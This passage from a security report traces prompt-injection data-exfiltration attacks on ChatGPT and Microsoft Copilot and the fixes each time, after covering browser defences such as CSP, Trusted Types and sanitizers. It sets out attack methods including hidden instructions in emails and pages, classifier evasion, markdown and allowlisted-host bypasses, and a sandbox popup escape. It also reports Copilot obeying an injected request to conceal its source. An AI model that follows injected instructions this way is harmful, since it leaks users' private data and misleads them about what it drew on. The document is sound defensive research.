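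Long allowlists made the problem worse, since one unsafe host is enough to allow a bypass. If each host independently had a 10% chance of serving something unsafe, a list of five hosts would have a 41% chance of containing an unsafe one, and a list of 12 would have a 72% chance. The median length in the study was 12, and 94.8% of policies of that length could be bypassed. The rate was probably higher than in this example because so many sites trusted the same few unsafe hosts.

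Google had the same trouble with its own allowlist. In February 2015 it introduced a host-based policy for Google Maps Activities, an application with four million monthly users. Engineers had to make five major changes that year to keep the application working. The list grew to 15 entries, and at least one of them still allowed a bypass.

The researchers were not neutral, since they proposed a replacement for host lists in the same paper. They counted policies that an attacker could bypass, whether or not the website had an injection flaw to exploit. The percentages apply only to scripts, so we can't use them to estimate how often an image list in an AI product will fail. But host lists in AI products later failed because of the same false assumption, that an approved host does only approved things.

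### Escaping in templates

The oldest of the redesigns works without browser support. Websites usually build pages from templates, which have slots for data such as a name or a search term. The application must escape this data, replacing special characters with harmless codes so that the browser doesn't treat the data as markup. The right replacements depend on the slot, so the same name must be escaped differently in a paragraph, a link's address, and a script.

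Traditionally, programmers chose how to escape each value, and one mistake could create an XSS flaw. A template system that escapes by context parses the template to work out what kind of slot each value fills, then escapes the value accordingly. Safety therefore no longer depends on every programmer remembering the rules. Kern (2025), in *Safe Coding*, argues that such mistakes are inevitable in large systems because safety often depends on distant parts of the program that no single developer can keep in mind. He says that neither training nor finding bugs after the fact has reduced injection flaws to an acceptable level.

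In a 2015 talk, Kern described how Google had used such frameworks to confine the risk of XSS to a small part of each program, which people could review by hand. He reported a drastic reduction in XSS bugs in several of Google's main services. But escaping turns all markup into plain text, so it can't help a site that wants to keep a user's formatting. It also doesn't cover code that changes the page later, in the browser.

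### One-time tokens for scripts

Weichselbaum and colleagues proposed that sites approve individual scripts instead of hosts. Each time the server sends a page, it generates a random token, called a nonce, and puts it in the policy and on every script that belongs on the page. The browser runs only scripts that have the token. An attacker can still inject a script that points to a trusted host, but can't guess the token, so the script doesn't run.

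A token-based policy is still an allowlist, but it no longer assumes that everything on a trusted host is safe. The main practical difficulty was that legitimate scripts often load other scripts, which don't have the token. The researchers added an option called "strict-dynamic", which passes trust from an approved script to any script it loads. Google Maps Activities switched to this system without rewriting because its scripts already had tokens. By the time of the paper, Google had not needed to change the policy again.

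Nonce policies leave some gaps. If an attacker can insert text into a script that has a nonce, the browser will run that text. With strict-dynamic, an attacker who controls the URL from which an approved script loads another can supply any script, whereas a host allowlist would have limited the choice. Even a perfect nonce policy doesn't stop attacks that need no script, such as form submissions that send data out and the image leak in AI chat applications.

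In 2016, fewer than 1% of Content Security Policies used nonces. Gmail, YouTube, Google Drive and several other Google products now enforce policies with nonces, as do Dropbox, Klarna and Monzo, according to Report URI's *Google chose CSP*. Report URI sells a monitoring service for these policies, but it bases this list on the headers the sites send, which anyone can check.

### Trusted Types

Nonces mainly protect against injected scripts. In DOM-based XSS, the code at fault is the site's own and already has the nonce. More than 60 browser functions can turn text into code, according to *Google's Recipe for Scaling (Web) Security* (Weichselbaum, 2024), and a large application may call them in thousands of places, any one of which can create a vulnerability if written carelessly.

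With Trusted Types, the browser rejects ordinary text in these functions and accepts only a special object, which the application has to create in a central piece of code called a policy. The policy might run the text through DOMPurify, for example, or reject it. Any call that skips the policy fails, so developers no longer have to assume that every call is safe. Google (2020) says that an application will be free of DOM-based XSS as long as its policy creates the objects safely. A policy that approves everything would provide no protection, but reviewing one policy is far easier than reviewing thousands of calls.

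Google has used Trusted Types since 2019. PortSwigger's *Google checks rise of DOM XSS with Trusted Types* quotes a report by Krzysztof Kotowicz, a Google engineer, which found "zero DOM XSS" in the applications that had switched. Report URI says that more than 130 services had switched, and that DOM XSS had previously made up more than half of the XSS reported to Google.

### A sanitizer inside the browser

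The Sanitizer API moves DOMPurify's work into the browser. An application gives the browser the outsider's text and the element it should go into. The browser parses the text, removes what isn't allowed and inserts the result. It doesn't turn the clean tree back into text, so there is no second parse to change its meaning. web.dev's developer guide *Safe DOM manipulation with the Sanitizer API* gives this as one of the two main improvements over DOMPurify. The other is that the browser has access to the destination element, whereas a separate library has to assume one.

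Braun's *Why the Sanitizer API is just setHTML()* explains why the API's main function both cleans and inserts HTML, which DOMPurify leaves as two separate lines of code. An application that uses the combined function cannot edit the text between the two steps or put it somewhere unexpected.

The API is a sanitizer with an allowlist, so somebody still has to decide which elements are safe. Its default list is strict. In an example from Mozilla's *Goodbye innerHTML, Hello setHTML*, the browser keeps a heading but deletes the image inside it, along with the attacker's code. Developers can loosen these settings, and DOMPurify's 2026 advisories suggest that many of the problems will come from the optional settings. The API is too new to have much of a record. ThreatCluster, an automated digest of security news, mentions two reported bypasses, which would be unsurprising, but its mention is weak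 evidence.

Browser support for the three newer mechanisms is as follows. The numbers are the first versions to support each one.

| Mechanism | Chrome | Edge | Firefox | Safari |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonce-based CSP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trusted Types | 83 | 83 | 148 (sources differ) | 26 |
| Sanitizer API | 146 | 146 | 148 | None |

Mozilla announced in February 2026 that Firefox 148 supports Trusted Types, but Can I use's *Trusted Types for DOM manipulation*, a widely used compatibility table, still showed the feature as off by default that April. Mozilla makes the browser, so its statement is probably more reliable. Missing support matters more for the Sanitizer API than for Trusted Types. Sites can't rely on the built-in sanitizer for Safari users, so they still need a library. Developers who use Trusted Types, however, usually fix unsafe calls so that their site works in Chrome,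 and these fixes protect people in every browser.

### Did XSS become rarer?

Allowlists and redesign almost certainly ended the cycle at Google. Around 2020, people were finding more than 100 XSS flaws a year in Google's web applications, according to Weichselbaum, who leads the company's web security team. By 2024 the team found almost none that an attacker could exploit in the hundreds of applications built on its hardened frameworks. These frameworks combine nonces, Trusted Types and safer programming functions, all turned on by default. *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety*, also from Google, is slightly more cautious, reporting a "drastic reduction" in common types of defect and rates near zero "in some cases".

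Google also pays outside researchers for the flaws they find. Report URI says that XSS made up 30% of these payments in 2018 and 4.1% in 2023, and calls this a fall of roughly 86% in Google's most expensive type of flaw. But this measures XSS's share of the payments, which would also drop if Google paid out more for other flaws. Report URI credits only CSP and Trusted Types, though Google was also improving its templates and automatic code checks over the same years, and the published figures don't show how much each change contributed.

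A comparison between Google's own products is more convincing. All of Google's XSS reports in 2023 concerned products that hadn't yet moved to Trusted Types. In the products that had moved, Google knew of no XSS in the previous three years from paid researchers, real attacks or its own tests. Both groups faced the same researchers in the same period, so a general decline in interest in XSS would have affected both. Google didn't choose the products at random, and the ones that moved early may have had cleaner code. But the group that moved came to include Gmail and YouTube, which researchers have good reason to attack. This is much stronger evidence than anyone produced for the browser filters.

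The evidence for the rest of the web is poor and doesn't show a clear decline in XSS. Mozilla notes that XSS has been among the top three web vulnerabilities for nearly a decade. That ranking suggests XSS hasn't declined much relative to other problems, but it can't show whether the total number of flaws has fallen.

Few websites have made the changes that Google made. Report URI cites a survey in which 21.9% of sites had some kind of CSP in 2025, up from 18.5% a year earlier. That figure includes weak policies, and the 2016 study showed that having a policy is weak evidence that a site is protected. Trusted Types appear in roughly one in ten page loads in Chrome. Since a handful of huge sites account for many of those loads, the share of websites that use Trusted Types is probably much lower.

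### What remains in old code

The main obstacle is that browsers have to keep old websites working. If Chrome disabled the 60 or so dangerous functions, many pages would break, so each site has to opt in to the new protections. Weichselbaum says that new applications get the protections automatically from Google's frameworks, while the security team has to add them to existing ones. For the older frameworks, he says only that Google has "strongly reduced" the number of XSS flaws.

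Even Google has made compromises. Its main search page reports violations of its strict policy without blocking them, and Google Cloud Console still lets approved scripts turn text into code, according to Report URI. Some Google applications also still use host lists, in a second policy that limits which outside companies' scripts developers may add to a page. Weichselbaum says this second policy is meant to protect against compromised suppliers, not to stop XSS.

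Mozilla says CSP was never adopted widely enough to protect most of the web's smaller sites, because it requires major changes to existing pages and continuous review by security experts. Mozilla hopes the Sanitizer API will help, since developers can often adopt it by replacing one function call with another. But someone still has to find and replace those calls, and some sites may no longer have a maintainer.

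For sites that can't do this, Cure53 offers DOMFortify. It uses Trusted Types to catch all HTML that old code or third-party widgets insert, and passes it through DOMPurify first. It also blocks the functions that run text as code. The owner doesn't have to rewrite the site, but the site's safety then depends on DOMPurify and on installing each fix when it comes out.

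## What happened after each ChatGPT fix?

OpenAI took about eight months to issue its first fix for the image leak in ChatGPT, and it has tightened or replaced that fix several times since. Researchers got past most versions, although the leak became slower and harder to set up. The leaks they published in 2026 mostly used parts of the product that the rule on web addresses didn't cover.

### April to December 2023

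Rehberger reported the leak to OpenAI in early April 2023, the same month Samoilenko demonstrated it publicly. In Samoilenko's version, as Willison describes it, the victim had to copy text from the attacker's website, which secretly added instructions, and paste the result into ChatGPT. OpenAI had no programme to reward outsiders for reporting flaws, so Rehberger dealt with the company by email and found little interest in a fix.

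Microsoft had fixed the same leak in Bing Chat by June. OpenAI meanwhile expanded ChatGPT with plugins, web browsing, a tool for running code, and custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that users set up and share). Rehberger argued that each addition increased the risk. ChatGPT still had no effective restriction on where images came from, so these early leaks were not bypasses. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* describes a live demonstration that captured a consenting person's conversation one day before the fix appeared.

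### The December 2023 address check

In December 2023, OpenAI added a check to the web version of ChatGPT. Before loading an image in an answer, the application sent the image's address to an OpenAI server, which classified it as safe or unsafe. The application didn't load images whose addresses were classified as unsafe.

OpenAI didn't publish how the server decided. Anyone who inspects a site can see its Content Security Policy, but outsiders couldn't inspect this check, and Rehberger could only guess that it might use Bing's search index. Two years later, the security company Tenable tried to work out the criteria by experiment. *HackedGPT* (2025), its report, suggests that the decision depended on whether OpenAI trusted the domain and subdomain, what extra data the address carried, and what had happened in the conversation. The check seems to have combined an allowlist of trusted domains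 with some kind of judgement about the rest. Rehberger found that it still let through some images from arbitrary domains.

The check tested each address separately, so it could miss information conveyed by which address was requested. If an attacker uses one address to stand for "a" and another for "b", a request for either reveals a letter, even though neither address contains anything private. Rehberger tried this with 36 addresses, one for each letter and digit, and nine passed the check. The resulting leak was slow, conspicuous and limited to a few characters, and Rehberger suggested reducing it further by capping the number of images in an answer.

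OpenAI had also relied on each app to run the check. The iPhone app didn't have it at first, and Rehberger later found it missing from the macOS app. He thought OpenAI might have put the check in the apps so that answers could appear on screen as the model wrote them, but noted that a check on the server would have protected every app.

Willison (2023) called the fix "half-baked" because it tried to recognise unsafe images instead of blocking all outside ones, and he predicted that a creative attacker would outwit it. *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* (2024), which studied a leak through ChatGPT's own web browsing, similarly expected a "cat and mouse game" between OpenAI and attackers as long as ChatGPT could open any address a user supplied. At the time, ChatGPT would open at most ten addresses per prompt, which limited one of the paper's attacks to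 ten characters per prompt.

### Trusted domains with readable logs

The next bypass was much faster because it could send out whole passages of text. In October 2024, Rehberger reported to OpenAI that the check allowed requests to at least two domains whose request logs an outsider could read. One belonged to a cloud service where anyone can rent storage. OpenAI had in effect assumed that only a domain's owner sees the requests sent to it, but a customer who rents part of this domain also sees the requests sent to that part. An attacker could therefore rent storage there and read the text from the logs.

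Rehberger presented bypasses of the check at Black Hat Europe in 2024 and published this one in 2025, in Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*. By then the flaw was more serious because ChatGPT had started to give the model details of past conversations, so one malicious document could expose earlier chats as well as the current one. Rehberger had asked OpenAI about a fix several times in the month before publication without getting an update, and he left the injected prompt out of the post. According to Embrace The Red, further changes stopped these attacks around August 2025, about ten months after the report.

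In a separate advisory, Tenable (2025) reports a different problem with the list of trusted domains. The check always approved addresses on a large search engine's domain, but the search engine uses some of those addresses to forward visitors to the results they click. An approved address could therefore lead to an untrusted site. Tenable couldn't add private text to the forwarding addresses, so this attack also leaked the text one character at a time. The advisory credits Rehberger with similar research published while Tenable was waiting to disclose its own.

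Tenable also examined a defence that kept private data away from outside text. When ChatGPT opened a web page, it passed the job to a second model, SearchGPT. This model had no access to the user's memories or conversation, so instructions hidden on the page could not make it leak them. But the defence did not stop SearchGPT's answer from bringing instructions into the conversation, where ChatGPT followed them. Tenable worked with OpenAI to fix some of the vulnerabilities it found, and confirmed that several of the attacks still worked after the move to GPT-5.

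### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

In the image attacks, the user's browser or app makes the request that leaks the data. ChatGPT can also make requests from OpenAI's servers when it opens a web page. In 2025, the security company Radware showed that these server requests had weaker protection than the image requests.

Radware's *ShadowLeak* is about Deep Research, an agent that spends 5 to 30 minutes reading sources before it writes a report. Radware connected it to a Gmail account containing an email with hidden instructions. When the user asked for a report on the day's emails, the agent found an employee's name and address in the mailbox and opened a web address that included them. Nothing appeared on screen, and the victim's employer couldn't have seen the request because it never crossed the employer's network.

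The December 2023 check limited where displayed images could come from, but Radware saw no comparable limit on the addresses that the agent could open. The main obstacles to an attack were the model's training to refuse suspicious requests and some inconsistently applied restrictions. Radware's first attempts failed, but after it rewrote the email several times, the attack succeeded every time in repeated tests. OpenAI had relied on the model to recognise harmful requests, which it could not do reliably, so an attacker could keep trying until something worked. Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware and acknowledged it on 3 September.

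OpenAI also restricted ChatGPT to opening addresses exactly as it received them, so it refused to add anything even if told to. This was a stronger defence than relying on the model's judgement because it removed the obvious place to put stolen data. But choosing between unaltered addresses can still reveal private information. Radware got past the restriction by supplying a set of complete addresses in advance and having ChatGPT choose among them. Radware's attack used the agent's own requests, but Rehberger had found the same weakness with images almost two years earlier.

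The new rule still slowed data theft. An address that ChatGPT can write freely may hold hundreds of characters, whereas a choice among 36 fixed addresses reveals one letter or digit, which is about 5.2 bits (log₂ 36). Stealing a long document this way would take thousands of requests. But a slow leak can still do serious damage, because stealing a six-digit login code would take only six.

Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a second rule that failed. ChatGPT's memory carries over between conversations, and OpenAI wanted to keep an attacker's email from planting instructions in it. OpenAI therefore blocked ChatGPT from using memory in any chat that had already used a connector, such as the link to Gmail. But a chat could still use memory first and a connector afterward, and Radware used this to make the leak continue in later conversations.

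Radware reported ZombieAgent on 26 September 2025. Bugcrowd, the company that handles such reports for OpenAI, reproduced it four days later, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. SecurityWeek covered the findings when Radware published them in January 2026. ZombieAgent defeated the rule OpenAI had introduced against attacks like ShadowLeak. Neither ShadowLeak nor the main version of ZombieAgent bypassed the December 2023 check, which governed only what ChatGPT displayed. Radware also got a less reliable version of ZombieAgent to work through images in the user's browser.

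### The web-index rule

On 28 January 2026, OpenAI explained a different way of deciding which addresses are safe. The new method checks whether the exact address was already public, whereas earlier checks had mostly depended on whether OpenAI trusted the site.

1. A crawler, a program that visits public web pages and records their addresses, builds an index of the web. It has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data.
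2. Before ChatGPT automatically fetches a page or an image, the system looks up the full address in this index.
3. If the address is there, ChatGPT fetches it.
4. If it isn't, ChatGPT either tries another website or shows the user a warning. The warning displays the address, says that it may include information from the conversation, and lets the user decide.

Rehberger understands that ChatGPT also accepts any address the user has typed into the chat, for the rest of that chat.

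Suppose ChatGPT has read a confidential email about a merger, and hidden instructions make it write a web address that ends with a sentence from that email. The crawler has no access to the mailbox, so it almost certainly hasn't recorded that address, and ChatGPT won't fetch it automatically. This holds whether the address is on the attacker's site or on a respected cloud service. The rule therefore deals with the 2024 bypass, and OpenAI doesn't have to find every trusted domain whose logs outsiders can read.

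Each entry in this allowlist permits one address, whereas an entry in a list of hosts permits everything on the host. Such a list would be far too long for people to maintain, so OpenAI needs a crawler. The crawler will miss some harmless addresses, such as very new pages or pages created for a single visitor. If it misses many, users will see the same frequent warnings that OpenAI objected to in strict lists of trusted sites. OpenAI's announcement gives no figures on how often that happens or how many leaks the rule stops.

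The only guarantee OpenAI claims for the rule is that the agent won't quietly leak a user's data through the address itself. A page in the index may still be misleading or contain instructions that the model follows. OpenAI calls the rule one layer among several and expects attackers to adapt.

Even that guarantee has an exception, which OpenAI acknowledges in the accompanying paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*. An address in the index existed before the conversation, but ChatGPT may still have chosen it based on the user's data. An attacker can publish pages and wait for the crawler to record them, though Rehberger says a reasonably large website probably has enough pages in the index already. Each request then reveals which page ChatGPT picked, as in ZombieAgent.

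Rehberger nevertheless calls the design "a significant improvement". An attacker has to prepare more, gets much less from each request, and may receive the requests out of order. Rehberger suggests making the attack harder still by having ChatGPT store each page for a few minutes or refuse to visit the same address twice in one session, so that an attacker couldn't keep reusing one address for the same letter. A short secret with few repeated characters could still leak. Rehberger hadn't tested whether OpenAI already takes either measure.

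OpenAI published the design in January but may have introduced it earlier. Rehberger links the paper to the changes of around August 2025. If the index was already in use by then, ZombieAgent worked despite it for several months, either because the attack used the exception or because the index didn't yet cover that kind of request. It's unclear from the published accounts which explanation is correct.

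### Features without the check

Rehberger's last concern was that some OpenAI developers might not know about the new rule or might not apply it to the features they build. PromptArmor had already found such a feature, the log viewer that OpenAI gives to companies building AI applications on its models. Developers use the viewer to read past conversations, and PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs* describes how it could leak data from an answer that a company's application had correctly blocked.

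PromptArmor demonstrated this with a mock application that helps a bank check its customers' identities. Instructions hidden in outside material made the model write an answer with an image address containing a customer's private details. The application classified the answer as suspicious, blocked it and flagged it for review. When a developer opened the log to investigate, the log viewer rendered the image and the browser sent the details to the attacker.

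The application's defence had worked as designed, but it relied on a withheld answer never being shown as a formatted page anywhere else. Stripping out images or showing users only plain text would not have changed the outcome, because the log held the original answer. Careful developers were arguably more exposed in one respect, because flagging suspicious answers gave them a reason to open the dangerous ones. PromptArmor found similar image handling in several of OpenAI's tools for building and testing applications.

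PromptArmor reported another gap in coverage on 17 November 2025. Bugcrowd closed the report as "not applicable" on 4 December, and OpenAI says it hadn't seen the report. After PromptArmor published its findings, OpenAI confirmed the flaw, reopened the report on 22 January 2026 and said that a fix was under way.

Another route didn't involve opening a web address. ChatGPT can run code in an isolated environment that is supposed to have no internet connection. In March 2026, Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* reported that this environment could send data out, and that a single malicious prompt could use it to leak messages and uploaded files. No rule about which pages and images ChatGPT may load would have stopped this.

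In May 2026, the security company Permiso showed that when ChatGPT summarised a web page, its answer could include links and images that an attacker had planted on the page. The images loaded automatically, according to Expert Insights' *ChatGPT Can Be Tricked Into Delivering Phishing Links From Any Web Page* (2026). This may not have been a failure of the index, because if the images were already public, the index would have permitted them and loading them wouldn't have sent the user's data anywhere. Permiso was concerned about phishing, since a fake security alert is more credible when it appears inside ChatGPT. OpenAI had said in January that the rule doesn't protect against deceptive content.

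### Lockdown Mode

In 2026 OpenAI also began to offer Lockdown Mode, a setting that mostly removes risky features instead of screening what they do. It introduced the setting for large organisations, schools and healthcare providers on 13 February and extended it to personal accounts from 4 June. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) says the setting disables some features entirely because OpenAI can't give strong, deterministic guarantees that data is safe in them.

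With Lockdown Mode on, ChatGPT can't use Deep Research or Agent Mode, which carries out tasks on websites. It can't download files for analysis, and it may not show images in ordinary answers. Users can't allow code in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing window, to connect to the network. ChatGPT can still read web pages, but only from copies OpenAI has already stored. This closes the exception the index leaves open. ChatGPT's choice of page might still depend on private data, but reading a stored copy sends no request to the attacker's server, so the attacker learns nothing from the choice.

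Willison (2026) was much more positive about Lockdown Mode than about the December 2023 check. Lockdown Mode blocks the route for getting data out, without relying on an AI model that an attacker could manipulate to decide whether a particular request is safe. He also inferred that ChatGPT's default settings do not protect robustly against a determined attacker. OpenAI's own description largely supports this inference. The company says that most users don't need Lockdown Mode, but also that the industry hasn't fully addressed some of the risks of connecting AI to the web.

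OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, says the setting doesn't affect network access in Codex, the company's coding assistant. In workspaces managed by an organisation, administrators choose which connected apps remain available, and OpenAI advises them not to let an app write anything where an outsider might see it. Personal users can turn the setting off for a single chat. OpenAI also says data could still escape through apps, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques.

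### The HTML preview bypass

Check Point, which had found the leak from the code environment, soon found an unforeseen route of this kind. In the same month that OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT gained a preview that displays a web page from code in a conversation. Code from a stranger can be dangerous, so the preview runs in a sandbox and asks the user before it contacts another site. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) explains that the sandbox's permissions still let pages open popup windows that could run outside the sandbox.

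OpenAI had tried to control popups by replacing the browser function that opens them with a version that requires approval. This would work only if a page had no other way to reach the original function. Check Point found one, and popups opened this way weren't subject to the sandbox or to Lockdown Mode. An attacker could deliver the code through a prompt, a custom GPT or a shared chat. In an older ChatGPT desktop app, the popup needed no click, so a malicious custom GPT could send out the whole chat history while the user was talking to it.

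OpenAI's fix, which it reported to Check Point on 18 September 2026, removed the two popup permissions from the sandbox. Without them, a page can't open a popup by any method. If OpenAI had blocked only the method Check Point used, another way of reaching the function might have turned up later. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* says that OpenAI made the change on its servers, so users had nothing to install. Check Point confirmed that its attack no longer worked and published the details on 5 November.

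Duggan (2026), in *Check Point Bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode With a Popup*, notes that Check Point reported no real attacks and didn't say how long the permissions had been in place. Duggan sees the flaw as part of a wider pattern in AI assistants, where each new feature creates a path that the security settings then have to cover. A week before Check Point's disclosure, Parameter Labs described another flaw in the preview, closer to ordinary XSS, that let a shared ChatGPT link run an attacker's code with access to the victim's account after one click. Check Point told The Hacker News that the two were separate vulnerabilities in the same component.

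### Which rules were denylists?

None of OpenAI's main address rules was clearly a denylist. The popup control came closest, because it intercepted one known way of opening a window and let any other through. Deep Research's refusals in ShadowLeak also worked somewhat like a denylist, since any action the model didn't recognise as harmful could go ahead. The December 2023 check mixed approaches, and its best-documented failures came from its allowlist of trusted domains, which permitted far more than OpenAI intended. The web index is a much narrower allowlist. Lockdown Mode is mainly a redesign, although the apps administrators permit still form an allowlist.

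The address rule in force at the time didn't cover ShadowLeak, the log viewer or the hidden channel in the code environment, so a better list of addresses wouldn't have prevented them. The preview bypass also avoided the index, but it did break a guarantee of Lockdown Mode. The table gives the date of each fix, except for the web index, where it gives the publication date.

| Date | Fix | Type of rule | Failed assumption |
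|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Address check for images, at first only in the web app | Apparently an allowlist of domains plus a judgement about other addresses | Only a trusted domain's owner can read its logs; a trusted address is the final destination; a harmless address reveals nothing |
| August 2025 | Fix for ShadowLeak; ChatGPT later opened addresses only as given | Restriction on altering addresses | An unaltered address can't carry private data (ZombieAgent, fixed 16 December 2025) |
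| January 2026 | Web index | Allowlist of exact addresses | The choice among public addresses reveals nothing (a limit OpenAI admits) |
| January 2026 | Log viewer fix, under way on 22 January | Not specified; the viewer had been outside the address rule | An answer that an application blocks won't be rendered elsewhere |
| February 2026; personal accounts from June | Lockdown Mode | Redesign, with exceptions | The setting covers every way out, including the HTML preview |
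| September 2026 | Popup permissions removed from the preview | Redesign, replacing a denylist-like control | None found in Check Point's retest |

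## What happened after each Microsoft Copilot fix?

Microsoft fixed the image leak in Bing Chat in about ten weeks, while OpenAI took about eight months over the same leak in ChatGPT. Researchers got past the defences of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the company's assistant for businesses, once in 2025 and twice in 2026. Each time, the data left through a Microsoft service that the browser was allowed to contact, which was Bing in both 2026 cases.

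The record covers three products, and a fix to one doesn't necessarily reach the others. Bing Chat was the chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine in 2023 and later renamed Copilot. Copilot Personal is the consumer version that followed. Microsoft 365 Copilot works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs, and can read whatever the employee using it can read, including emails, meeting notes and shared files. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted it by mid-2024, according to the case study *EchoLeak*. Attacks on Copilot Personal don't count as bypasses of fixes to Microsoft 365 Copilot.

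### Bing Chat in 2023

Rehberger reported the Bing Chat leak on 8 April 2023, and Microsoft told him on 15 June that it had fixed the problem. In his demonstration, a user discussed a web page with Bing Chat, and the page's text contained hidden instructions. An attacker could have planted them in a reader's comment or an advertisement. The instructions delayed the leak by two exchanges, which showed how much control an attacker had over the rest of the conversation.

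The part of the fix visible to Rehberger was a Content Security Policy that allowed images from four Bing hosts, including the main Bing website. Microsoft couldn't block every image because Bing Chat still had to display pictures it made for users. Embrace The Red adds that Bing Chat seemed to have put Rehberger's test domain on some kind of "dirty list". That would have been a denylist, which an attacker could have avoided by registering another domain.

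Rehberger's retest showed that the original attack no longer worked, but he didn't describe any attempt to use the four permitted hosts as relays.

### EchoLeak's three layers

Microsoft 365 Copilot had several defences by January 2025, when Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, reported an attack that bypassed them all. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains that the attacker only had to send an email. When the victim later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot searched the mailbox for relevant material, found the email and followed the instructions in it. The search selected messages by topic, so an outsider's email that seemed relevant could end up beside confidential files.

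The first defence was Microsoft's injection classifier. Aim Labs got an email past it by writing the instructions as if they were meant for the employee who received the email, and by never mentioning Copilot or AI. The classifier relied on a difference between instructions written for a model and those written for a person, but in an office the two often look the same. Ravia also blames a shortage of realistic training examples, since an injection can be about almost any subject and in any tone or language. Microsoft could train the classifier on this email, but that would mainly help against similar emails.

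Next, Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers. In Markdown, a link's address can come directly after the words that the user clicks or elsewhere in the text. Microsoft's link remover caught only the first form, but the renderer turned both into working links. The bypass was a parser disagreement as well as an ordinary denylist failure.

Using that gap alone, Aim Labs could build an attack that needed one click from the user. Markdown images have the same two forms as links, and the remover missed the same form for both. The researchers could therefore replace the link with an image, which the browser would request without a click.

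The last layer was an allowlist in the page's Content Security Policy, which stopped the browser from loading images from the attacker's server. The full list, which Ravia published, has 29 different entries, more than twice the median in a 2016 study of script policies by Google researchers. Eleven of the entries cover every subdomain of a site. Most of the hosts belong to Microsoft services such as Office, SharePoint, Teams and Bing.

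Aim Labs searched these hosts for any that would contact another server on request, and found two. SharePoint, which hosts websites for organisations, had a function that fetched outside content. An attacker could use it through their own SharePoint site, but only after the victim accepted an invitation to that site. Teams had a similar function for previewing web content, which required no action from the victim. When the browser requested an image through Teams, Teams fetched it from the attacker's server, using an address that contained the private data. Microsoft had assumed that an approved host would do only what Microsoft intended, as many websites had assumed in their script policies.

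Aim Labs also bypassed a feature that might have alerted the victim. Copilot normally names the documents it used for an answer, but Aim Labs included an instruction in the email asking the reader not to mention the email, and Copilot did not name it.

Ravia argues that these were symptoms of a deeper fault that let text from outside the organisation direct the model to private data inside it. He calls this an "LLM scope violation" and compares the term with "stack overflow", which names one kind of memory bug. Once engineers had singled out that kind, they could build a specific protection against it. Copilot's three layers were meant to catch the instructions on the way in or the data on the way out, but none of them separated outside text from inside data.

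Microsoft began repairs in April 2025 and completed them server-side in May, according to the case study. Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. Willison (2025) called the attack an extended version of one already seen in a dozen products.

The case study describes two changes by Microsoft. Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from outside content, which fills a gap in a denylist. Microsoft also reportedly gave customers options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations. This is closer to a redesign because the attacker's text never reaches the model, but Copilot then also can't use helpful messages from customers and suppliers. Bing remained on the allowlist.

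### Reprompt and CoSnitch in Copilot Personal

The security company Varonis reported the next two attacks, which targeted the consumer version of Copilot. A link to Copilot can contain a question, much as a link to a search engine can contain a search term. Copilot treated that text as a prompt from the user, even though whoever made the link had written it.

In the first attack, Reprompt, a single click let Varonis extract the victim's name, location and details of events from the chat history. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) reports that the attack kept running after the victim closed the chat. Varonis told Microsoft about the attack in August 2025, and Microsoft patched it in January 2026.

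Varonis found the second attack, CoSnitch, by asking Copilot why each time it refused a request. From its explanations, the researchers gradually learned how its safeguards worked. The attack again used a link that started a prompt as soon as the victim clicked it. If the victim had connected Copilot to Gmail, Google Drive or a calendar, the prompt could collect data from those too. A web page could also plant instructions in Copilot's long-term memory when Copilot summarised the page, and the instructions remained there even after the victim changed their password.

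TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* dates the CoSnitch report to December 2025 and the fix to mid-August 2026. Varonis therefore reported CoSnitch before Microsoft patched Reprompt in January, so it wasn't a response to that patch. But the patch evidently didn't stop CoSnitch, even though both attacks began with a prompt in a link. TechRadar speculated that Microsoft's August fix was to tell Copilot to stop explaining its safeguards, which would make the weakness harder to find without removing it.

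Neither account describes data leaving through an image or link in a displayed answer, so there is no good reason to count Reprompt or CoSnitch as a bypass of a rendering fix. They matter here mainly because Varonis then tried the same kind of link on Microsoft 365 Copilot.

### SearchLeak and the late sanitizer

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack on Enterprise Search, the part of Microsoft 365 Copilot that searches a company's emails, meetings and files. The researchers were surprised that a prompt in a link worked there, since Microsoft was supposed to protect the business version better. The link led to a genuine Microsoft website, so tools that look for suspicious addresses were unlikely to block it.

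Microsoft's sanitizer wrapped the output in a code block, which makes a browser show markup as plain text. It didn't have to recognise every dangerous kind of markup, so in that respect it was much better than the link remover in EchoLeak, but it ran too late.

1. Copilot searches the mailbox and starts writing an answer that contains an image. The image's address includes private data.
2. The browser displays the answer piece by piece as it arrives, and requests the image as soon as it reaches it.
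3. Copilot finishes the answer.
4. The sanitizer turns the markup into plain text, and the image disappears from the page.

If an answer takes eight seconds to write and the image appears after two, the browser requests the image about six seconds before the sanitizer starts. The finished page looks safe, so anyone who tested only that page would conclude that the sanitizer worked. Engineers call this a race condition because the result depends on which of two processes acts first.

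The browser filters of the 2010s often failed because a server changed the text after the filter had checked it. In Copilot, the browser acted on the text before the sanitizer had finished, so an attack could work without the text changing. Varonis recommends sanitizing the output when it is displayed. A vendor could also hold the answer back until the sanitizer has finished, but users would wait longer to see anything.

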